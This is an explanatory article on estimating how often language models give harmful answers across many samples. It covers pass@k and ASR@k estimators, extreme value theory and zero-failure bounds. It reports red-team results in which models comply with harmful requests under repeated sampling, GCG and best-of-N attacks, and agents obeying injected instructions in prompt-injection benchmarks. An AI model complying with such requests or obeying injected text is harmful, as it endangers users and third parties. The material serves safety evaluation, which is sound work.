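# Estimating the Chance That One of Many Language Model Samples Is Harmful: Extreme Value Theory and Average-Based pass@k

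## How often a model gives a harmful answer when it is asked many times

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, choose their words partly at random, so the same request usually gets different answers. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. The training usually works, but a model that has refused a request 9,999 times may still comply on the next attempt. A typical safety test samples one or a few answers per request, while the public sends language models billions of requests every day. Evaluators therefore want to estimate, from a small test, how likely it is that at least one of a very large number of answers will be harmful.

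One approach is to measure the average failure rate over a modest number of answers and extrapolate from it. Another is to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample and the far tail of a distribution. Hydrologists with only a few decades of river records use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in several centuries.

### Samples and judges

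A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a separate procedure picks one. Under greedy decoding, the procedure always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and an output produced this way is called a *sample*. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and higher ones give improbable tokens a better chance.

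In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples per harmful request from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at a range of temperatures, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer peaked near a temperature of 1.0. At lower temperatures the model repeated the same rigid refusals, and at much higher ones the text became incoherent.

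Evaluators can't read millions of outputs, so they use a *judge*, which is usually a classifier or a second language model and occasionally a person. A common choice is the judge that comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives each output a *harm score* of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on severity. Evaluators then choose a cutoff to turn the score into a *harm label*, a yes-or-no verdict. Angell and colleagues count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful, whereas Beyer and colleagues count anything above 0.5. On a finer scale, an output that scored 0.6 would be harmful only under the second cutoff.

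An evaluator can use either labels or scores to measure how often a model fails, but needs scores to measure how bad its worst answer was. Beyer and colleagues record this as "harm severity", the highest score among all the samples drawn for a request.

### From one sample to many

Write p for the *harm probability* of a prompt: the chance that one sample for that prompt gets a harmful label. Angell and colleagues call it query risk. It belongs to a particular combination of model, prompt, temperature and judge, and it can change when any of them does. If samples do not influence one another, k of them all come out harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one harmful sample is

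1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer to a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 1% after 100 samples, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. For k samples that each have probability p of being harmful, this chance is close to kp as long as kp is small. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The service would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on about 37% of days.

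Prompts differ in p, so the figure for a whole test set is an average over prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) defines *pass@k* as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all prompts. The measure is common in tests of mathematics and programming, where a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts solves it. When used for harmful compliance, it is called *attack success rate at k*, or ASR@k.

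The evaluator does not know p and has to work from counts. Suppose that b samples for a prompt include s harmful ones. The obvious move is to put s/b in place of p, but for k above 1 this gives an answer that is too low on average, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards and random errors in s/b lose more on one side than they gain on the other. The standard estimator avoids this:

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

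Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator counts all the groups of k samples that can be chosen from the b samples, and the numerator counts the groups with no harmful sample. Each group has the same chance of containing a harmful sample as k new samples would, so the share of groups that contain one is an "unbiased" estimate, meaning that it is right on average. With b = 10, s = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups, of which 56 are harmless, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting 2/10 into the formula for p would give 49%.

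The estimator needs b to be at least k. For example, ten samples contain no group of eleven, so C(10, 11) is zero and the fraction is undefined. No unbiased estimator exists when k is greater than b, because the expected value of any estimator that uses b yes-or-no trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most b, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k.

If 100 samples for a prompt are all harmless, the chance p that a single sample is harmful could be 0, but it could also be 1/1,000, because a prompt with p = 1/1,000 gives 100 harmless samples about nine times in ten. Over 10,000 samples, that prompt is almost certain to give at least one harmful answer, while a prompt with p = 0 never will. Kazdan and colleagues use between 1 and 100 samples per prompt to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, then check the predictions against 10,000 held-out samples per prompt. Any such prediction requires an assumption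 beyond the counts, for example that pass@k follows a power law in k.

### Ten thousand samples per prompt

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, at temperature 1.0, from five models with safety training. The prompts were plain requests, such as one for a deceptive email that would get people to reveal their banking details. None contained a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get around the refusal training. They also took one greedy output per prompt for comparison. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one harmful output.

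| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to about five of the 313 prompts under greedy decoding, and to roughly 230 at least once in 10,000 samples. The right-hand column estimates ASR@10,000, because when b and k are both 10,000 the unbiased estimator is 1 for any prompt with a harmful sample and 0 for the rest. The left-hand column uses greedy decoding, so it is not exactly ASR@1. A prompt whose greedy output is a refusal can still have a harm probability of several percent, so some of the increase in each row comes from switching to random sampling and would appear after a handful of samples.

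The ranking of models also depends on k, so a comparison using a few samples per prompt can favor a model that is worse under heavy use. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With few samples, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per prompt it gives them to more, and by 10,000 it is ten points worse.

Even 10,000 samples can miss rare failures. A prompt with p = 3/10,000 has a one in twenty chance of producing no harmful answer in the whole run, so the 82% of prompts on which Olmo-3-7B never failed may include many that would fail eventually. The judge's mistakes also accumulate with k, just as real failures do. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, then 63% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once. Angell and colleagues accept that judges err, but they used the same judge and the same prompts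 throughout. If false alarms are about equally common on every model's outputs, they can explain no more than the 17.9% of prompts on which Olmo appeared to fail, and the figures for the two Llama models and Qwen are far higher. It is less clear how far the results apply to the largest commercial models, because all five models are small and the experiment covers only single requests to models that do not reason at length before they answer. The main purpose of the work was to make such runs unnecessary by using importance sampling, which takes less compute, to estimate small values of p.

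Repeated sampling also helps an attacker who already has a jailbreak. Automated attacks that optimise a prompt usually use almost all their computation to refine the wording, then draw a single greedy output. Beyer and colleagues tested five such attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and drawing many outputs per prompt at temperature 0.7. With the same amount of computation, the extra samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling also matched the greedy baseline's level of harm with up to 100 times less computation.

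The ranking also changed with the number of samples under an attack called GCG, which appends a string of optimised tokens to the request. With one sample, Google's Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 37%. With 50 samples, Gemma's rate rose to 87% and Llama's to 79%.

Beyer and colleagues also found that the harm scores fell into two or three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but irrelevant or incomplete answers at about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above that. The GCG attack mostly turned refusals into compliance and did little to make compliant answers more harmful.

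### What laboratories report

Among the leading developers, Anthropic publishes attack success rates at several values of k, mainly for *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well against other models. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. For most models from other developers, the success rate with fifteen attempts was between 24% and 53%.

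These numbers have the form of ASR@k, but k is the number of attacks tried, whereas for Angell and colleagues it is the number of fresh samples drawn from one unchanged prompt. The numbers therefore reflect both the model's randomness and differences between attacks. They also describe a product more than the model alone, because in 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs a safety classifier switched the task to an older model.

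A second test in the same document gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on and without the extra detectors for injected text, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The two models were much closer in the number of scenarios with at least one success, with 31 of 40 for Fable 5.1 and 27 of 40 for Opus 5.

Earlier figures show that a single-attempt rate can be a poor guide to the rate over many attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% on ten and 63% on a hundred. If every attack on every scenario had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026,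 VentureBeat gives attack success rates of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

Other developers published less, according to VentureBeat's comparison of the safety documents available in mid-2026. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, and neither Google nor Meta showed how the attacks' success rate grew with the number of attempts.

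Anthropic also sometimes reports only an average. It ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, and gives only the average refusal rate, 90.3%. That leaves about 59 runs without a refusal. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, ASR@10 would be 10% if those runs all came from six requests, and 97% if they came from 59 different requests.

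### Where the tail is

An evaluator who wants to predict the results of a few million samples from a few hundred can extrapolate three things. The first is the upper tail of the harm scores for a single prompt, which determines how bad the worst of k answers is likely to be. The clumps that Beyer and colleagues found, on a scale that stops at 1, make it doubtful that this tail thins out smoothly enough for the usual theory. The second is the upper tail of harm probabilities across prompts. A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some of them will be more dangerous than the worst one tested. The third is the lower end of those harm probabilities, close to zero. Prompts there look safe in every small test, but how ASR@k climbs at large k depends on how many of them have a small positive p, such as 1/100,000, and how many have a p of exactly zero.

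Extrapolating any of the three tails assumes that it continues beyond the data in the same way it behaved within them. It also assumes that the draws are independent and come from an unchanging source, although attackers adapt and developers update their models. It is still unclear whether language models meet these conditions closely enough for extreme value theory to outperform a plain extrapolation of average pass rates, and for which of the tails.

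## When the average harm rate is enough and when it misleads

The *average harm rate* of a model is the mean of the harm probability p over all the prompts the model might receive. An evaluator can easily estimate it by drawing prompts at random, taking one sample for each, and finding the share that the judge labels harmful. Multiplying the rate by the number of future uses gives the expected number of harmful outputs, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to turn test results into forecasts for a deployed service. At an average rate of 1 in 100,000, a million uses will produce ten harmful outputs on average. This holds whether a few dangerous prompts cause all the harm or every prompt causes a little, and it holds even if the outputs influence one another, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The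 forecast depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats it with three definitions: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus any other non-refusals, and all of these plus gibberish.

For the most serious harms, a developer cares less about the expected number than about the chance that any will occur. The average harm rate is sometimes enough to estimate that chance, depending on how people use the model, for example whether one person sends the same prompt thousands of times or a million people each send a different one.

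### One prompt, many samples

If someone sends one prompt k times and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single sample is harmful. The only unknown is p, and the harm probabilities of other prompts are irrelevant. The chance of seeing no harm shrinks exponentially, by a factor of 1 − p with each sample. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this exponential pattern on each of 128 mathematics problems and each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. This is a mild check, because the standard estimator of pass@k treats a prompt's samples as interchangeable and gives a nearly exponential curve for almost any set of counts.

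When p is small and k is large, a simpler formula is nearly exact. The number of harmful samples then follows, very closely, a *Poisson distribution*, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. Its only parameter is the expected count λ = kp, and the chance of exactly j events is e^(−λ) λ^j / j!. The chance of none is e^(−kp), so the chance of at least one is about

1 − e^(−kp).

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013), a thesis on the errors in such approximations, includes a proof that the error in this one is at most p for any k.

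For the service with a million requests a day and a one-in-a-million risk on each, λ is 1, so the chance of at least one harmful output in a day is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote on this example, where they multiply the number of requests by the risk of each and give the result, 1, as the probability.

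Around this point, the answer is also sensitive to errors in p. The chance of at least one harmful output would be 39% if the true p were half as large and 86% if it were twice as large. The practical difficulty with a single prompt is therefore measuring a very small p accurately.

Extreme value theory can't help with that when each output is only labeled harmful (1) or harmless (0). At least one of k outputs is harmful when the largest of their labels is 1. The theory's central result concerns maxima shifted and rescaled to suit the number of observations. For many distributions, the rescaled maximum follows one of three families of curves more and more closely as that number grows. The largest label is 0 with probability (1 − p)^k and 1 otherwise. As k grows, the probability of a 0 goes to zero, so the maximum is almost surely 1, and rescaling can't spread that single value into a curve.

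The same obstacle arises whenever the highest possible value has a positive probability. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* explains that the chance that the maximum stays below any sequence of thresholds can then only converge to 0 or 1. A harm score capped at 1 has this problem if some outputs score exactly 1. Some discrete distributions do have a limit. If values from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution are rounded up to whole numbers, their maxima still have the usual limit, because there is no highest value and the chance that a value reaching a given step goes no higher becomes negligible far out in the tail. For yes-or-no labels, the lack of a limit doesn't matter because the exact formula is available.

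### Many tries at each of many prompts

For a list of prompts, the evaluator wants ASR@k, the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the prompts. Averaging p first to get m, then computing 1 − (1 − m)^k, overestimates ASR@k for any k above 1 unless every prompt has the same p.

Suppose that half the prompts have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, so that m = 0.01. With 500 tries, the shortcut gives 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The true share is about 50%, because almost every prompt in the first half produces a harmful output (the chance that one doesn't is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004) and no prompt in the second half does.

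This follows from *Jensen's inequality*, the rule that the average height of a downward-bending curve at several points is never greater than its height at the average point. In the example, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^500 has a height of 0 at p = 0 and almost 1 at p = 0.02, so the average of the two heights is about 0.5. At the average point, p = 0.01, the curve's height is 0.993.

With two tries, ASR@2 is the average of 2p − p², while the shortcut gives 2m − m². The difference is exactly the variance of p, which is 0.0001 in the example, so the shortcut is wrong by a hundredth of a percentage point. After 500 tries it is wrong by 49 points. More tries require more information about p because expanding (1 − p)^k gives every power of p up to p^k. ASR@k therefore depends on the averages of p, p², p³ and so on, and the average harm rate is only the first of these.

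Prompts with p near 0 also barely affect the average, but they matter most at large k. With p = 1/100,000, for example, half a million tries have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one harmful response. Prompts with p = 0 never produce one, so ASR@k can't exceed the share of prompts with p above 0. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention hard refusals and safety filters as reasons why some requests might have a p of exactly zero, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

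If each prompt's own observed harm rate is put into the formula instead, the estimate tends to be too low rather than too high, and the error can be large when k is far above the number of samples. Feng and colleagues used this method to predict ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts at each of HarmBench's 159 requests, then compared the predictions with the measured values. They tested all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. The predictions were too low in eleven combinations and correct in the one where the attack broke every request. The average error was 12 percentage points, and the largest was a prediction of 65% when the true figure was 88%. Much of the shortfall comes from requests that survived all 100 attempts, because the method gives them zero chance of harm at any k.

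In the same experiments, the ranking of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. On a single attempt, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts succeeded more often than a crude method that randomly changes letters and capitals. By 15 attempts per request, the crude method had overtaken it, and after 1,000 it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the two single-attempt averages alone.

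### A fresh prompt for every sample

Now suppose that each of n users sends a different prompt, drawn independently from the same population, and receives one answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of at least one harmful answer the *aggregate risk*. For a particular set of prompts with harm probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

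Before deployment, nobody knows which prompts will arrive, so a forecaster has to average the risk over all possible draws of n prompts. Each prompt is drawn independently and has an average chance of 1 − m of producing a harmless response, where m is the average harm rate. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the average chance that all n responses are harmless is (1 − m)^n. The aggregate risk is therefore exactly 1 − (1 − m)^n, which depends on the distribution of harm rates only through its average.

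This formula failed for repeated tries on the same prompt, but it works for fresh prompts. If half the prompts have p = 0.02 and half have p = 0, then 500 fresh prompts bring a 99.3% chance of at least one harmful output. Repeated tries on a prompt with p = 0 never produce a harmful output, but each fresh prompt has a 50% chance of coming from the half with p = 0.02.

The formula requires a good estimate of m, which is hard to get if rare prompts cause most of the harm. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has p = 0.5 and all the others have p = 0. Then m = 0.00005, and over 100,000 uses the risk is 99.3%. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of including no dangerous prompt. In that case every output will be harmless, even if the evaluator draws a million samples for each prompt.

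The other 10% of tests are misleading too. If a test includes one dangerous prompt and the evaluator measures its p accurately, the estimated average is 0.5/1,000, ten times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, since its mean over all possible tests is correct, but any single test of this size gives either zero or at least ten times the true average.

If every prompt had p = 0.00005 instead, the average harm rate would be the same, but the evaluator could measure it by drawing many samples for almost any prompt, whereas testing more prompts helps when the harm is concentrated in a few of them. Real models show signs of both patterns. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high harm probability. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift p enormously. For one request about spreading xenophobic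 attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a p of about 1 in a million. They had another model rewrite the request 25 times without trying to make it more dangerous, and one of the rewrites had a p of 0.19. Because of that one rewrite, the average p over the original and its rewrites is at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the figure for the original wording.

### The most dangerous prompt

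An evaluator may also want to know how high p will be for the most dangerous of n prompts. This matters if an attacker can find that prompt and reuse or share it. Jones and colleagues call the highest p among n prompts the *worst-query risk*. As the table shows, it can differ greatly between two populations with the same average harm rate.

| | Every prompt has p = 0.00005 | One prompt in 10,000 has p = 0.5, the rest 0 |
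|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Chance of any harm over 100,000 fresh prompts | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Share of prompts broken in 100,000 tries each | 99.3% | 0.01% |
| Highest p among 100,000 prompts | 0.00005 | 0.5 (almost certainly) |

In the left-hand population, an attacker needs about 14,000 samples for an even chance of a harmful output, whichever prompt they choose, but in the right-hand population they need only one sample once they have found a dangerous prompt. A developer could make the right-hand population safer by blocking a few prompts, but this would not help with the left-hand one.

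The average harm rate limits how common dangerous prompts can be. The share of prompts with a p of at least τ is at most m/τ, because a larger share would by itself push the average above m. With m = 0.00005, at most one prompt in 10,000 can have a p of 0.5 or more, and in the right-hand population exactly that many do. But if a deployment receives more than 10,000 prompts, this limit still allows an expected count of one or more such prompts.

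If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose p is at most τ, then all n prompts stay at or below τ with probability F(τ)^n, and at least one exceeds it with probability 1 − F(τ)^n. With 100,000 prompts, this is 63% if F(τ) is 0.99999, but only 10% if F(τ) is 0.999999. The evaluator therefore needs to know F to the sixth decimal place, while a test of 1,000 prompts measures it in steps of 0.001. The forecast depends on a very high quantile of p, the level that only the top 0.001% of prompts exceed. Jones and colleagues estimate such quantiles by extrapolating from the highest values of p in the test, a problem suited to extreme value theory.

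### What a test with no harmful outputs can show

Safety tests often end without a single harmful output. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, show how to calculate an upper limit for the true rate, and warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless. If each of n independent samples has probability p of being harmful, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

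p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If p were any higher, all n samples would be harmless less than 5% of the time, so this is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For n above about 30, this limit is close to 3/n (the *rule of three*), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 harmless samples, for example, the upper limit is about 3 in 1,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to public safety benchmarks. With no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs 73% of the time on a test with 313 prompts, the size of StrongREJECT. To bring that chance below 5%, a benchmark would need almost 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight compared has 2,100. If the harm rate is 1 in 100, a benchmark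 needs only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight have at least that many.

The limit applies to a single prompt's p if all n samples come from that prompt, and to the average harm rate if each sample comes from a fresh random prompt. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 samples for each of 313 random prompts and finds no harm in any of the 3.13 million outputs. The average p of those 313 prompts is then probably below one in a million. But the evaluator has tested only 313 prompts from the wider population, so up to about 1% of that population could still be dangerous.

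The reliability of a zero count also depends on how well the judge detects harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. If a judge recognises only half of all harmful outputs, the rule of three limits the rate of *recognised* harm to 3/n, and the true rate could be as high as 6/n.

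A clean test says much less about a deployment that is larger than the test. Putting the exact upper limit into the formula for k further samples gives

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

If all n samples in a test are harmless, the highest chance of at least one harmful sample among k deployment samples that is still compatible with the test at the 95% level depends on the ratio of k to n. It is 3% if k is a hundredth of n, 26% if k is a tenth of n, and 95% if k equals n. If k is ten times n, it is nearly 100%, so the test rules out almost nothing. To lower the limit to 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 harmless test samples for every deployment sample.

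These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. To make a best guess, an evaluator has to add an assumption, and when k is far above n, the answer depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose that 1,000 samples for one prompt are all harmless and the evaluator wants the chance of any harm in the next 10,000. A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely gets 91%. A second analyst, who starts with a probability of one half that p is exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1, gets 0.09% from the same test.

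After a test has found some failures, its designers may still want to know how likely a new kind of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the combined probability of all unseen kinds, which is meant to remain valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The paper compares this limit with an earlier method based on the number of failure types seen exactly once, since many such types suggest that others remain unseen. The comparison repeatedly draws 3,000 sessions from a set of 4,961 whose failure types are already known, so both methods can be checked against the true probability of an unseen type. Such limits cover the kinds of failure that a test has missed, but they do not measure how dangerous the worst prompt is.

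### Where a model of the tail could help

Tail models extrapolate from the most extreme observations, so they need observations that differ in degree. A thousand labels that all read "harmless" give them nothing to extrapolate from. But if the evaluator estimates p for each of the thousand prompts, and the highest values are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, those values provide at least some basis for guessing how often a p of 0.1 will occur. No tail model can predict the harm in a population where one prompt in 10,000 has p = 0.5 and the rest have p = 0, because most tests of 1,000 prompts would include only prompts with p = 0.

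Measuring this gradation by plain sampling takes many samples. With 100 samples per prompt, the estimates of p can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and many prompts will share the same value. The generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for values above a high threshold, is continuous, so it does not account for ties. *Discrete Extremes* (Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2017) discusses this mismatch and proposes alternatives for data that come in steps. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues raised the number of samples per prompt from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced any harmful output.

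With good estimates of p, a model of the upper tail could help forecast p for the most dangerous prompt in a deployment. It could also improve an estimate of the average harm rate when much of that average comes from prompts worse than any in the test. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, taking most values of p from the test and the highest ones from the fitted tail.

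For a single prompt with yes-or-no labels, there is no tail to fit, so effort is better spent measuring p. Forecasting ASR@k requires a model of how p varies across prompts once k exceeds the number of samples per prompt, but at large k the forecast depends most on the lower end of that distribution, near p = 0. The two analysts got 91% and 0.09% because they made different assumptions about that region, and modeling the most dangerous prompts would not have helped to choose between their answers.

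## The mathematics of maxima and of tails

Let F(x) be the chance that one observation is at most x. The observation could be the harm score of a sample or the harm probability of a randomly chosen prompt. The rule for the most dangerous of n prompts applies to the largest of any k independent observations:

Pr(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)^k.

Evaluators estimate F from limited data, and raising that estimate to a high power magnifies small errors. Extreme value theory helps because the far tails of very different distributions have nearly the same few shapes, which a curve with two or three parameters can describe.

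### Three limits for the largest value

For any fixed x with F(x) below 1, F(x)^k shrinks to zero as k grows, so the maximum moves towards the highest possible value, or towards infinity if there is none. For the distribution of the maximum to settle into a stable shape, one has to shift and rescale the maximum as k grows, much as the central limit theorem does with sums.

Suppose that some numbers a_k > 0 and b_k make the distribution of (maximum − b_k)/a_k approach a limit that is not concentrated on a single value. By the *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem*, the limit must then be a *generalised extreme value distribution*:

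H(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The parameter μ sets the curve's location, σ its scale, and the tail index ξ the weight of its upper tail. The formula applies wherever the square bracket is positive. For ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. In their draft textbook *Extreme Values*, Smith and Weissman credit Fisher and Tippett with first stating the theorem in 1928 and Gnedenko with deriving it more rigorously in 1943.

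The sign of ξ separates three types of limit, and a familiar distribution leads to each.

**Gumbel (ξ = 0).** An exponential observation with mean 1 exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The chance that the largest of k such observations is at most log k + x is (1 − e^(−x)/k)^k, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as k grows.

The Pareto distribution is an example of the **Fréchet case (ξ > 0)**. A Pareto observation exceeds x with probability x^(−α), for x of at least 1. The maximum of k independent observations, divided by k^(1/α), is at most x with probability (1 − x^(−α)/k)^k, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)) as k grows. The tail index ξ is 1/α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

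**Weibull (ξ < 0).** The maximum of k observations drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is just below 1, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If we subtract 1 from the maximum and multiply by k, the probability that the result is at most x is (1 + x/k)^k for negative x, which approaches e^x as k grows. Here ξ is −1. Engineers use the name Weibull for the mirror image of this limit, because Weibull studied the strength of materials, which depends on the weakest element.

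The practical difference lies in how fast the extremes grow as observations accumulate.

| Limit | Example | ξ | Level that 1 observation in 100 exceeds | Level that 1 in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential, mean 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet | Pareto, α = 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Weibull | Uniform, 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The normal distribution also has a Gumbel limit. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) lists the tail index ξ of many other distributions, including the Cauchy, which has ξ = 1.

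One can often find ξ from the *reciprocal hazard*, which is the chance of exceeding x divided by the probability density at x. It roughly measures how much further values tend to go once they have reached x. For the exponential example it is 1 everywhere, for the Pareto it is x/α, and for the uniform it is 1 − x. The slopes of these lines are 0, 1/α and −1, which are the tail indices of the three distributions. For other smooth distributions the slope changes with x, and if it converges as x approaches the top of the range, its limit is ξ.

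The theorem restricts the form of a limiting distribution but does not guarantee that one exists. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/log x, the slope increases without bound, and no shifting and rescaling gives the maximum a limiting distribution.

### Values above a threshold

The maximum is only one number, and a sample usually contains other large values that carry information about the tail. The *Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem*, from the mid-1970s, covers all values above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions as before, the exceedances over u come closer and closer to a *generalised Pareto distribution* as u rises towards the top of the range. The chance that an exceedance is greater than y is then approximately

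S(y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. If ξ is negative, no exceedance can be larger than σ/|ξ|, and S is zero from there on.

The two theorems describe the same tail. When F(x) is close to 1, F(x)^k is nearly exp{−k[1 − F(x)]}. For this to match the formula for H, the tail 1 − F(x) must be close to 1/k times [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). The probability that an observation above u also exceeds u + y is the tail at u + y divided by the tail at u. The factor 1/k cancels, leaving an expression of the form S(y) with the same ξ and a new scale. Pickands proved that a distribution has one kind of limit exactly when it has the other.

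Extrapolation depends on a property called *threshold stability*. If exceedances over a threshold u follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ, then exceedances over any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). A curve that is correct above a threshold within the data is therefore also correct at levels that no observation has reached. Similarly, the maximum of several independent draws from a generalised extreme value distribution also follows a generalised extreme value distribution, with the same ξ but a new location and scale.

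### Fitting the curves to data

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 scores. In the *block maxima* method, they split the scores into, say, 100 blocks of 100, keep the highest score in each block, and fit H to those 100 maxima. They usually fit H by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. The fitted H describes the largest of 100 scores, so H^100 describes the largest of 10,000.

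In the *peaks-over-threshold* method, the evaluator chooses a high threshold, such as the level that 5% of scores exceed, and fits S to the 500 exceedances. This keeps every score above the threshold, whereas the block method discards the second-highest score in a block even if it exceeds the maximum of every other block. According to *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025), statisticians gradually moved away from block maxima because the method wastes data in this way.

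Bücher and Zhou found that neither block maxima nor threshold exceedances are better for all data. If the data follow a Fréchet distribution, every observation already fits H exactly, so blocks of one work perfectly. If they follow a Pareto distribution, every observation can serve as an exceedance. When the two methods improve at the same rate as data accumulate, block maxima usually give estimates with less variance but more bias. Block maxima are the only option for old river records that preserve just the highest level of each year. Evaluators of language models have every score and no natural block such as a year, so a threshold is usually more convenient.

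Either way, the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, fitted H to 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a weather station in southern California, the strongest of which was 92 miles per hour. With blocks of one day, the fit implied 50-year gusts far above that record. Fits to longer blocks roughly agreed with one another and implied lower 50-year gusts.

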